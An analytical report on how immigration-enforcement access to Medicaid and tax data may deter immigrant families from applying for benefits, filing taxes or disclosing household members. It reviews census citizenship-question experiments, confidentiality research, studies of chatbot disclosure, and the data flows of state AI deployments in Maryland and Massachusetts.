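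Some states require their own agencies to give information to immigration authorities. CHLPI describes a Louisiana law that requires state agencies to check the citizenship status of people who apply for benefits and report noncitizens to immigration enforcement. A Mississippi measure requires state bodies to share information about individuals when federal immigration authorities request it. In other states, legislatures passed 12 bills in 2025 that strengthened protections for state records. The mother's risk therefore depends on her state as well as on federal policy.

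### Whether people stayed away from Medicaid

There is much less evidence on how people responded than on what the agencies did. In July 2025, the states filed statements with the court from health care providers and from Medicaid officials in California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the statements described widespread fear, immigrants leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care.

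The officials and providers could see what was happening in their own programs and clinics, and Chhabria accepted their evidence that the states would probably suffer irreparable harm. But they wrote their statements to win a lawsuit, about a month after the news broke, so they could not yet have had much data. They also had no comparison group.

In a KFF survey later in 2025, about half of immigrant adults were worried about health data sharing. Among immigrants likely to be undocumented, 48 percent said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. The question covered any immigration concern, so people who feared meeting agents on the way to a clinic would also have answered yes.

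CHLPI notes that immigrant enrollment in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, fell after rising for years. The timing seems consistent with fear of the data transfer, which was first reported in June 2025, but large immigration raids began in Los Angeles that same month. A parent who stopped going out because of the raids would have missed appointments and renewal deadlines even if she had never heard of the transfer. Comparing counties with more and fewer ICE arrests would not separate the two effects. It would mostly measure the effect of arrests, because news about Medicaid data reached every county at once.

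A drop in enrollment caused by changes in eligibility can also be mistaken for an effect of fear. California closed Medi-Cal to new applications from undocumented adults in January 2026. This can't directly explain a decline in 2025, although news of the plan may have led some people to think they had already lost their coverage. The federal cuts came later still. *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid* (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, 2026) reported that many immigrants with legal status, including refugees, would lose eligibility from October 1, 2026. Ordinary renewals also remove people every year because their income has risen or they did not return a form.

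The injunctions may help separate the fear of data sharing from these other causes. From August 2025, CMS could not share data from the first 20 states, but ICE could still get data from most others. If families were responding to the real risk, enrollment among citizen children with noncitizen parents should have fallen less in the protected states. The smaller response to Secure Communities in sanctuary cities suggests that people notice such differences.

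The comparison would still be difficult. Los Angeles, Chicago and Minneapolis, all in states that sued, had major enforcement operations in 2025 or early 2026, and fear of the raids could hide any benefit from the injunction. Many families may also not know that their state sued, and those who do may not trust the injunction after the events of January.

Researchers could also look at emergency Medicaid, where undocumented people are most likely to enter federal records. Claims for planned treatment can fall for many reasons. Births are more useful because people can't postpone them. If hospital births stayed level but fewer mothers let the hospital bill Medicaid, fear of the record would be a more likely explanation than fear of leaving the house, since these women still came to the hospital. Researchers would also need to check whether the women had lost eligibility or found other coverage.

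### Whether people stopped filing taxes

Filing taxes, unlike enrolling in Medicaid, is a legal requirement. Someone who avoids Medicaid gives up a benefit, but someone who doesn't file can owe penalties and may lack returns she later needs as evidence in an immigration case. An employee can also lose a refund, since her employer has usually withheld tax from her pay. People should therefore be less likely to stop filing than to leave a benefit program, even if they are equally afraid of ICE.

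Some tax preparers with immigrant clients have reported losing business since the agreement. They know their clients and can ask why someone didn't return, but that person may have filed online, gone to another preparer, left the country or avoided the office because of arrests nearby. Preparers who have lost many clients are also more likely to talk to reporters than those whose business is steady.

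Official counts include everyone who files, but the regular totals are too broad to show a change among people without Social Security numbers. Suppose that they file 4 million of 160 million returns, and one in ten of them stops filing. The total would fall by only 0.25 percent, which an ordinary change in employment could easily hide. Researchers would need counts of returns filed with the special taxpayer numbers these people use, by year and preferably by state. Even those counts would not show which people kept filing but gave an old address.

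The agencies signed their agreement about a week before the April 2025 filing deadline, after most people had filed. The 2026 season was the first in which people could respond fully, and by then a court had blocked the policy. A drop in filings in 2026 would suggest that the block had not reassured people, while steady filings could mean either that the block had reassured people or that they had never been very afraid.

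The best-known estimate of the effect is a forecast published in April 2025 by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. It projected that sharing tax data with immigration authorities could cost the federal government between $147 billion and $479 billion in revenue over ten years, with a middle estimate of $313 billion. The range is wide because it was so uncertain how many people would stop complying. The Budget Lab made the forecast before the IRS had shared any of the 47,289 records, so it isn't evidence of what taxpayers later did. Revenue also might not fall as much as filing, because the government keeps the tax that employers withhold from workers who never file.

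### Britain and Singapore

Under an agreement that took effect in January 2017, Britain's National Health Service gave the Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, the last known addresses of patients suspected of immigration offenses. Doctors and charities described patients who had put off care out of fear, and a parliamentary committee called for the sharing to stop. In May 2018, the government limited it to cases involving serious crime.

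These accounts show that some patients were afraid, but not how many stayed away. In October 2017, the government also began requiring hospitals to charge many overseas patients before planned treatment, so a migrant who missed an appointment that winter might have feared the Home Office, the bill or both.

Singapore's TraceTogether program used a phone app or a small token to record which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could trace COVID-19 infections. Ministers had promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, the government told Parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, and then confirmed that they had used it in a murder case. The next month, Parliament passed a law limiting police access to seven categories of serious crime.

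Nearly 80 percent of residents had joined by the time of the announcement, and participation did not collapse afterward. But the government was preparing to require the app or token for entry to shops, workplaces and other public places. The participation figures also don't measure how people used the app. Someone who objected could check in at the door, then turn off Bluetooth, which the app needed to record nearby users, and still count as a participant.

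## Experiments and interviews on what people disclose, and to whom

Enrollment figures don't show what people leave off a form. A parent who enrolls her son in Medicaid but doesn't list her brother is counted the same way as a parent who reports everyone at home. To study disclosure, researchers need to compare people's answers with those similar people give when they have less to fear. Experiments with a citizenship question come close to this, because researchers randomly gave some people a more frightening form. Most research on chatbots is weaker because it relies on what people say they have told a chatbot or would tell one.

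### A citizenship question on the census form

A census form, like a benefit application, asks who lives at an address. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross ordered the Census Bureau to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The law forbids the bureau to give anyone's answers to immigration authorities, so people who feared the question were afraid of a disclosure that was already illegal. The Supreme Court kept the question off the form in 2019.

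In October 2018, Baum, Dietrich and colleagues gave 9,035 people an online questionnaire modeled on the short census form (*Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census*). About half of them, chosen at random, also had to say whether each member of their household was a US citizen. The researchers deliberately recruited many Hispanic respondents, who could answer in English or Spanish. The table shows how often people skipped the questions that followed, and what share of household members they reported as Hispanic.

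| Respondents | Later questions skipped: without and with the citizenship question | Household members reported as Hispanic: without and with |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9% and 30.0% | 35.0% and 31.0% |
| Hispanic | 34.4% and 38.8% | 59.4% and 53.4% |
| Hispanic, from Mexico or Central America | 9.0% and 19.2% | 83.7% and 75.4% (not significant) |
| Hispanic, from Puerto Rico or Cuba | 12.1% and 13.0% (not significant) | 85.7% and 81.3% (not significant) |
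| Non-Hispanic | 19.0% and 20.9% | 9.8% and 8.4% (not significant) |

Skipping more than doubled among people from Mexico or Central America but barely changed among people from Puerto Rico or Cuba, most of whom are citizens. This contrast suggests fear of what the answer could lead to, because mere annoyance at the question should have affected both groups. However, both groups were small, and going by the published test statistics, the difference between them is only just significant.

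Most of the extra skipping came from people who gave up on the form. The share who skipped at least 80 percent of the later questions rose by 3.35 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.15-point rise in skipping overall. When a respondent gave no answer for a household member, the researchers counted that person as not reported Hispanic. Much of the apparent drop in Hispanic household members may therefore come from these abandoned forms rather than from people hiding their ethnicity. A benefit agency could see from its own records that someone had abandoned an online application, but not that an applicant had left out a relative.

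Baum and colleagues projected that the citizenship question would have reduced the number of Hispanics reported in the 2020 census by about 6.1 million (range 5.8 to 6.4 million). That range is far too narrow, because the 4-point drop it is based on could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.9 points. The online panel also differs from the census in that its respondents can quit without consequences, while the law requires people to answer the census and the Census Bureau keeps reminding those who don't.

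The same experiment included a small test of whether the recipient matters. Half of the respondents, again chosen at random, saw a line at the bottom of the consent form saying that the researchers would share responses with the Census Bureau. These people skipped more of the first four questions, but not significantly more of the later ones. The researchers say the survey company's restrictions made this part hard to test, and many people may not have read the line.

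### The Census Bureau's own test

In June 2019, the U.S. Census Bureau sent invitations to 480,000 addresses and randomly assigned each to a form with or without a citizenship question. The bureau's *2019 Census Test Report* gives a response rate of 51.5 percent with the question. The rate without it was 52 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Citizenship Question Would Not Have Lowered Census Response, Test Finds* (2019), and the difference was not statistically significant.

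The national average hid a modest effect in areas where more than half of the residents were Latino. The response rate there was 1.1 points lower with the question, according to MPR News' *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019). People who received the question were also less likely to identify as Hispanic, although the groups that did and didn't receive it should have been alike. NPR (2019) put the largest differences in response at 2.4 percent. The bureau warned that the legal fight over the question, which the Supreme Court decided a few weeks into the test, might have affected the results. News of the fight could have frightened people, and news of the ruling could have calmed them.

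Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, linked the households in this test to other records on their members. They compared households made up only of US-born, non-Hispanic white people with households where at least one person probably lacked legal status. The citizenship question widened the gap in response rates between the two groups by more than 2 percentage points. Households that did respond were also more likely to leave someone out, according to KUNR's *A new study quantifies how a citizenship question would likely hurt census* (2025). In the example family, that person would probably be the brother.

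Other researchers had predicted larger effects before the bureau ran its test. The political scientists Matt Barreto and Chris Warshaw asked people in a survey experiment whether they would take the census, according to a report quoted by America's Voice, an immigration advocacy group. Brown and his coauthors forecast the effect from response rates to the census and the American Community Survey, which already asks about citizenship.

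| Evidence | What it measures | Effect of the citizenship question on response |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and Warshaw | What people said they would do | Down more than 2 points overall, 6 among Latinos, 11 among the foreign-born |
| Brown and coauthors | Forecast from earlier surveys | Falls 5.8 points more in households that may have noncitizens than in all-citizen ones |
| Census Bureau test, all addresses | What households did | Down 0.5 points (not significant) |
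| Census Bureau test, majority-Latino areas | What households did | Down 1.1 points |
| Brown and Heggeness | What households did, linked to records | Gap widens by more than 2 points |

The groups differ from row to row, so the figures can't be compared exactly. Still, people said they would react much more strongly than households in the test did. Barreto and Warshaw's respondents faced no consequences for saying no, and some may have wanted to register an objection. The forecast's weakness is that it draws on the American Community Survey, which is much longer than the census form, so immigrant families may respond less often for reasons such as language or time.

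The measured effects are small partly because they count only whether a form came back, not what people wrote on it. Brown and his coauthors also found that noncitizens were 36.2 points less likely than citizens to give an answer about citizenship that matched government records. Differences in their other characteristics explained only 6.2 of those points. Brown, Heggeness and colleagues report in *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* that people listed as noncitizens in the records often skipped the question or answered that they were citizens. Some of them may have become citizens before the records were updated. But if even half of the mismatch comes from people's answers rather than outdated records, false or missing answers are a much bigger problem than unreturned forms. Someone who is afraid may also prefer a false answer to a blank, since a blank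 can look like an admission.

### Promises of confidentiality

If fear of later use keeps people from answering, a promise of confidentiality should help. The sociologist Eleanor Singer began testing this in the 1970s. In an experiment published in 1978, interviewers approached a national sample of more than 2,000 American adults. Singer varied how much the interviewers said about the questions, whether they promised confidentiality and whether they asked for a signature. The promise did not change how many people agreed to the interview, but those who received it answered more of the sensitive questions. Asking for a signature led some people to refuse the interview.

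In 1995, Singer and two colleagues combined the results of existing experiments on promises of confidentiality. The promises slightly improved response when the questions were sensitive but made no clear difference when the questions were harmless.

Promises of confidentiality can also make people more wary. In experiments that Singer published with Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz in 1992, people who read a more elaborate assurance expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. They seem to have reasoned that nobody would make such a long promise about something trivial.

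The threshold formula helps reconcile these results. For someone who already fears that ICE will read the form, a believable promise lowers p, her estimate of the chance of harm. For someone who had never thought about it, p was close to zero, and a paragraph about who will not see her answers can only raise it. The same leaflet could therefore reassure the mother and worry her citizen neighbor. In most of the experiments, the promises came from researchers, who have little reason to break them and no power over the person answering. An agency that has broken a promise before will have a harder time being believed.

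Many people worry about how their data will be used even when a strong law protects it. Slides by Brown and Heggeness report results from a survey the Census Bureau ran before the 2020 census. Among foreign-born respondents, 32.5 percent were extremely or very concerned that the bureau would share their answers with other agencies, and 34.0 percent that someone would use the answers against them. Among other respondents, the figures were 24.0 and 22.0 percent. These are stated worries, and most of the people who had them may well have filled in the census form.

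Baum and colleagues cite earlier research in which people answered more often, and more truthfully, when they were anonymous than when researchers knew who they were and promised to keep their answers confidential. An agency has to know who an applicant is to decide a Medicaid case, but it can explain which relatives count as part of a household without asking for a name.

### Telling a machine instead of a person

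Some people find a machine easier to talk to than a person. The best-known experiment on this, *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas et al., 2014), predates today's chatbots. Adults answered health screening questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a person was controlling the interviewer and others that it was fully automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosure and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more openly, and observers rated them more willing to disclose.

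The experiment partly measured observed behavior, which makes it stronger evidence than most of what came later. But the researchers must have kept a record of every session, because observers rated them. The experiment varied who participants thought was listening, but not whether a record was kept. No participant had reason to think that an answer might reach the police or an immigration office.

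Responses to the citizenship question on the American Community Survey, however, suggest that removing the interviewer doesn't always produce more answers. According to the slides by Brown and Heggeness, the Census Bureau has to fill in a missing answer to this question more often for people who complete the survey on their own than for those who don't. This doesn't show that people trust an interviewer more than a form, because nobody assigned people to either method at random, and an interviewer can ask again when someone hesitates.

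In interviews, chatbot users describe both sharing personal information and holding it back, and sometimes the same person does both. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Ten valued the chatbots' compassionate, nonjudgmental manner, and eleven had shared personal details such as their age, location or symptoms. Yet nine worried about the government accessing or monitoring such conversations, and fifteen had deliberately withheld information. One of them said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't."

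Fifteen of the 18 participants were comfortable with, or neutral about, using chatbots for reproductive health in general, but most of them felt differently when the subject was abortion. In the states with bans, six said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it because of the legal risk, and two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four would not. With so few people, the difference between states is only suggestive. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed only people who had used a chatbot for reproductive health questions, so the study leaves out anyone too frightened to start.

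*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 73 people in 17 countries, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. A respondent from a rural, religious area said she would be much more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person who might be biased. Another had used one before he told the people around him about his sexuality. A third feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people. He admitted that this sounded like a conspiracy theory, but said he tries "not to leave a record."

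### Why both reactions make sense

Talking to a chatbot can be less embarrassing because no person is listening. But fear of later use depends on who can read the conversation afterward, and a chatbot may create a fuller record than a person would. A caseworker who hears that a mother's brother sleeps on her sofa may not write it down, but if a chatbot company saves the conversation, it has the remark word for word.

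The threshold formula can include both. Suppose the mother would pay $50 to avoid telling a caseworker that she has run out of food, but would feel no embarrassment in telling a chatbot. She can't be deported for being hungry, so she tells the chatbot. Mentioning her brother doesn't embarrass her, but she counts his deportation as a loss of $100,000. If she thinks a saved conversation raises the chance of his deportation by a tenth of a percentage point, telling the chatbot adds an expected loss of $100, and she would sooner tell the caseworker or nobody. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show how the same woman can tell a chatbot about one thing and hide another from it.

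If this is right, people should tell machines more about things that are shameful but lawful, and less about things that the authorities could act on. The interviews by Kaleva and colleagues fit this, since many people who discussed menstrual symptoms were unwilling to discuss abortion. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot or a person, tell some in each group that nobody will keep a record of the conversation, and ask about both kinds of secret. Lucas and colleagues varied only the listener.

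What people disclose also depends on whether they have anyone else to ask. Many of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a professional or had nobody else to ask. People without a trusted caseworker or a community group nearby may disclose despite serious privacy worries, while those who have such help can hold back over minor ones. On average across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, but the plausible range runs from 18.6 points less to 0.5 points more. The comparison group had only 13 people, and respondents also gave reasons for not using chatbots that were unrelated to privacy, such as wrong or flattering answers.

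Chatbot users sometimes also worry about exposing someone else. One respondent in the study by Hobbs and colleagues did not want to ask for advice about a relationship because the other person had not consented. One participant interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues shared a chatbot account with a partner and learned about the partner's health through it. Both cases resemble that of a parent in a mixed-status household, who may be safe herself but can endanger a relative by describing who lives with her.

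### How a sympathetic tone affects disclosure

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Most believed that a chatbot can't feel or care, but almost all said they had shared more when it seemed to understand them, including details about grief and trauma. One participant saw the absence of real feeling as an advantage, because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Another found it harder to open up to a robotic chatbot.

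A few participants assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would also take better care of their information. This is risky because a company can change a chatbot's tone without changing how it stores conversations. One participant described letting down their guard and giving away identifying details without noticing. But two people felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded sympathetically to their irritation, and one of them said this made them less open.

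Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy, though a few typed instead of speaking because they thought they revealed more aloud. All of these findings rely on what participants remember doing. Cao and colleagues did not compare conversations with a warm and a cold chatbot, so they could not measure how much more people disclosed because of its tone. People who felt understood may also have had more to say before they started.

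In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger online experiment. They asked 1,388 Dutch adults from a representative panel to imagine using a chatbot after seeing a doctor or psychologist. Each person read one scenario about a less sensitive condition, such as anemia, and one about a more sensitive condition, such as an eating disorder. Participants then rated how likely they would be to share personal information such as medical data. The average rating was 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

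The sensitivity of the condition had no detectable effect on this willingness. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the caution about abortion in the American interviews, because an eating disorder is private but not illegal. The Dutch scenarios therefore varied stigma without including the threat of punishment. Sensitivity could also appear to have no effect if a chatbot reduces embarrassment but people still worry somewhat about leaks, since the two effects could roughly cancel out.

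Willingness to disclose was more closely related to perceived benefits than to perceived risks. People who rated the benefits one standard deviation higher were 0.46 standard deviations more willing to disclose, while the same increase in perceived risk went with a drop of 0.18. Beets and colleagues measured these perceptions rather than assigning them at random, so the results may partly reflect that people who already like chatbots rate everything about them favorably. The risk measure also averaged ten general risks, and someone who sees a 5 percent chance that a relative will be deported is weighing something quite different from the risk of bad advice.

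### Whether the recipient matters

Under contextual integrity, people should care a great deal about who receives their information and why. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the topic, whether the user had consented, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

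| Change in the scenario | Change in how appropriate people found it |
|---|---|
| Recipient is a government agency instead of a hospital | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Recipient is a big tech company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism instead of improving the user experience | −1.4 (not significant) |
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.2 |
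| Personally identifying information left in | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.4 |

This null result is fairly precise. On a 100-point scale, a government agency could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 points worse than a hospital to 1.9 points better. The effects that Tran and colleagues did find are small, and the evidence for the anonymity effect is weaker than they report. They give a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic of 2.36 corresponds to about 0.02.

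One explanation is that people found nearly all of this sharing unacceptable. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, so a worse recipient could not lower it much. Many participants may also have stopped reading closely by the thirtieth scenario. The phrase "a government agency" is also broad enough to include a library service. None of the recipients was an immigration or police agency, and few ChatGPT users in a general sample would have reason to fear one. Most people objected in the PerryUndem poll, where the question mentioned deportation and Medicaid data. The study's result therefore gives little reason to think that benefit applicants would be indifferent to ICE reading their conversations.

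Tran and colleagues also report that 47 percent of people had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, about 35 percent had discussed personal finances, and 13 percent had sought legal guidance. Yet 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and people on average doubted that their own would stay private. These findings can be consistent, because people can raise a topic without revealing personal details. Someone can ask how diabetes affects the kidneys without saying that she has it, and she may value the answer enough to accept a small risk.

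Real conversations are better evidence, and Tran and colleagues cite analyses of public collections of them. Researchers found email addresses, health conditions and even passport numbers in these collections, which shows that some people are far less careful than surveys suggest. But the logs contain only what people typed, so they would not show that a woman wanted to ask about a miscarriage and didn't. People who let others collect their conversations are also probably less cautious than average.

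### Attitudes to AI in government

People may judge a chatbot on an agency's website differently from one they chose themselves. Most of the evidence on AI in government comes from asking people their opinions. Route Fifty's *Majority of applicants say they’d use AI agent to navigate public benefits* (2025) reports that 87 percent of American respondents to a survey by Salesforce, which sells AI agents, said they would use one to help them with government processes. A person's willingness to use an agent doesn't show what they would type into it.

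In May 2023, the Pew Research Center, which is independent, surveyed 5,101 American adults about data privacy. Among those who had heard of AI, about four in five thought companies' use of it would lead to personal information being used in ways people had not intended or would not be comfortable with. The poll is more than three years old, and many more people have used a chatbot since. Its results don't contradict Salesforce's, because many people use services whose data practices they distrust.

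Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail. At random, the text described officials doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and one problem. The problem was that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

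Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control from 4.14 to 4.50. In the groups that also read about one of the three problems, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of people in these groups wanted the government to use less AI.

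The welfare result is relevant because people felt less in control even when the AI worked well. But the questions were about the country as a whole, such as whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives, and participants didn't have to apply for anything or disclose any information. The description of opaque AI raised data privacy and opaque decisions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A general British sample also includes many people who have never claimed welfare and may not think about it as claimants do.

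The US Administration for Children and Families planned to survey people who receive benefits about AI. *Instrument 3. Survey of AI Opinions* (2024) describes ten situations and asks how comfortable people would be with each. In one, a person applies for cash assistance or SNAP and immediately gets an AI-generated notice that she is eligible, though a human may later revise it. In others, an AI assistant records a person's conversation with a caseworker, or an AI program scans everyone's case files for signs of mental health problems or child abuse.

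In *Constituent Engagement Related to Use of AI* (2024), the Administration for Children and Families planned to survey up to 100 people and summarize the findings in an internal memo. It said the sample would not be representative. The results do not appear to be public. The survey was partly a response to an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The questionnaire measures only comfort. It has no questions about whether people would say less with the recorder on, or who they would expect to hear the recording.

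The survey's promise of privacy is also less exact than it seems. Right after learning that a research company, Mathematica, is running the survey, people read that nobody outside "our research team" will see their answers. But the agency's plan allowed the agency to have the information too, and people were to answer on the agency's survey platform. People who depend on the agency's programs might not consider it part of the research team, even if the agency does.

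## Commercial AI assistants in benefit agencies and where the data goes

Benefit agencies have so far bought commercial AI mainly for their own staff. An applicant who distrusts a chatbot on an agency's website can ignore it, but she usually can't tell whether the caseworker on the phone is using one. Research on what people tell chatbots mostly involves people who chose to talk to a machine, so it largely leaves out applicants who don't know whether their caseworker is using one.

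### Assistants for residents

Maryland has the most ambitious plan for an assistant that residents would use themselves. Axios reported in *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* on November 13, 2025 that the state would use Claude, Anthropic's language model, in chatbots that help people apply for food aid, Medicaid and cash aid. Anthropic also lists WIC and says the assistant will suggest other programs that residents might qualify for. The governor's office says in *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership* that people should also be able to update their information and track their applications through the assistant.

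Using a chatbot to change an address or look up an application matters for privacy because the chatbot has to connect the conversation to a case. A chatbot that only explains the rules doesn't need to identify the user.

Maryland may not have launched this assistant yet. The State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases*, an inventory of the state's AI, still says the human services department "intends to deploy" a chatbot for questions about programs and applications. A companion list, *Systems and Software Use*, gives that chatbot's vendor as "TBD." These entries could be out of date or describe a different project. But a later press release from the governor's office, *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption*, mentions the Anthropic partnership without saying that the assistant has launched.

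Since June 2025, a smaller Claude chatbot has answered questions in two languages about SUN Bucks, which helps families buy groceries for school-age children in the summer. By February 2026, 17,000 people had used it for 48,000 interactions, or just under three each, according to the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). More than 600,000 Marylanders received SUN Bucks in 2025, so the chatbot had about 3 percent as many users as the program had recipients. Families already on SNAP, cash aid or Medicaid don't have to apply, according to an outreach guide from the Maryland Department of Human Services. Many of them therefore had no reason to ask the chatbot anything, so the low figure doesn't show that people were wary of it.

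Outside government, more than 5 million people a month check their SNAP balance on an app from the company Propel. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two tests with users whose monthly deposit had not arrived, usually because of a paperwork problem. In California, about 1,300 people used a step-by-step web form. AI wrote the form's code, but users did not talk to a model. In spring 2025, about 1,000 people across the country used a chat assistant that Propel had built on another company's software.

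In both tests, people who got the help regained their benefits somewhat sooner than a randomly chosen control group, and more of them did so within the month. Propel calls the improvements modest. In the chat test, 53 percent of those offered help used it. The other 47 percent may have distrusted it, missed the message, or already known what was wrong. Everyone in the tests was already on SNAP and had installed the app, so the tests did not include the most fearful families.

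### Tools for staff

On February 13, 2026, Massachusetts announced a ChatGPT assistant for its whole executive branch (Office of the Governor of Massachusetts, *Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). The state is giving staff access in stages, and Government Technology puts the number who will get it at nearly 40,000. The contract with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs for three years and costs about $4.3 million a year, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

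ChatGPT is a general office tool for drafting, summarizing and research, and many employees will never use it for anything sensitive. But a benefits worker who wants it to summarize a difficult case has to give it facts from that case.

Other tools can work with much less personal information. In May 2026, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator with Anthropic. It connects Claude to federal, state and county SNAP policies so caseworkers can ask questions about them. A caseworker can ask, without typing either name, whether a citizen child qualifies when his mother doesn't. The partners also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients, and those would need personal data.

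In July 2026, California and Anthropic agreed on a 50 percent discount for state departments that buy Claude. The state's Medicaid department already uses it for internal work, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). Cities and counties can buy at the same price, including the county offices that handle most of California's SNAP and Medicaid applications. The announcement doesn't mention an assistant for applicants.

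Nava, a company that builds government services, has published the most detailed evaluation of a staff tool. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot looked up program rules in approved documents and linked to those documents. About 65 percent of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time.

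Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how much such a tool could help by giving 125 caseworkers difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers without help answered 49 percent correctly. Those who saw suggestions that were right at least 96 percent of the time answered 76 percent correctly. But on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

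Nava's real chatbot answered 85 percent of the questions correctly. An accurate tool could help a frightened applicant even if she never knows about it, because it could help her caseworker tell her which questions she may leave blank. A wrong suggestion could lead the caseworker to ask for information the applicant didn't have to give.

### A remark about a brother, by phone

In December 2025, the Massachusetts Department of Transitional Assistance (DTA), which runs SNAP in the state, began a pilot that uses AI on eligibility calls. The pilot is separate from the ChatGPT contract. Much of the public information about the pilot comes from records that a local news outlet obtained for The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye*. The system transcribes the call live and writes a summary, which the caseworker can edit before saving it in the caller's file. DTA had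 processed about 400 calls this way by around March 2026.

Suppose the mother lives in Massachusetts and calls about her son's SNAP benefits. When the caseworker asks who is at home, she says that her brother, whose visa has expired, is sleeping on her sofa. A notice before the call told her about the AI and let her opt out, but she didn't know then that she would mention her brother.

| Where the remark is | Who holds it | How long they keep it | Who else might get it |
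|---|---|---|---|
| Live transcript | The pilot system, which the consulting firm Accenture helped build | The system does not save full transcripts, according to its technical documents | Nobody later on, if no copy survives |
| Text sent to the language model | The company that runs the model, which The Shoestring does not name | Not reported | Investigators with a warrant, or opponents in a lawsuit |
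| Technical logs | Not reported | The state's survey of AI uses left the plan for this data "to be defined" later | Depends on who holds them |
| Summary in the case file | DTA, in its eligibility system, BEACON | As long as DTA's existing rules require | Agency staff, auditors and, in some circumstances, immigration authorities |

The Shoestring's reporting also does not establish whether anyone may train a model on these calls. The state's technology office withheld all details of 31 of the 40 AI uses in its survey, along with technical logs that could help confirm how it handles residents' data. None of the nine entries it released recorded a privacy impact assessment, although the spreadsheet had fields for one. After an appeal, the state's supervisor of public records ordered the office to show her the withheld records so she could judge whether it had to release them.

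The summary matters most for the mother because it is kept and has her name on it. The new tool is partly meant to make case notes more consistent, so passing remarks could end up in the file more often. A summary could even record the brother's immigration status, which the application form lets her leave out.

Whether the model includes the remark depends partly on its instructions. DTA declined to release them, calling their development proprietary. The caseworker can delete the remark before saving, but this protects the brother only if she notices it and decides it doesn't belong.

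Massachusetts' Medicaid program, MassHealth, is testing a similar system at a call center that finds other insurers that should pay a patient's bills. According to The Shoestring's records, that project runs on Accenture's servers, outside the environment the state set up to protect its data.

### The same remark, typed

If the mother instead lived in Maryland and used the planned assistant, she would type the remark herself. Government Technology reports that Maryland will use Claude's business version for employees and its application programming interface (API), which lets the state's own software send text to the model and show the reply. Software like this usually resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so a single sentence about the brother could reach Anthropic's servers a dozen times in one chat. The state would probably keep its own copy too, especially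 if the chat changed her case.

As of 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms barred the companies from training on a customer's data unless the customer agreed. The companies generally deleted text sent through their APIs within 30 days, except in cases of suspected abuse or legal obligation, and some customers could arrange for them to keep nothing. A state can negotiate different terms. The two announcements of Maryland's partnership don't give a retention period.

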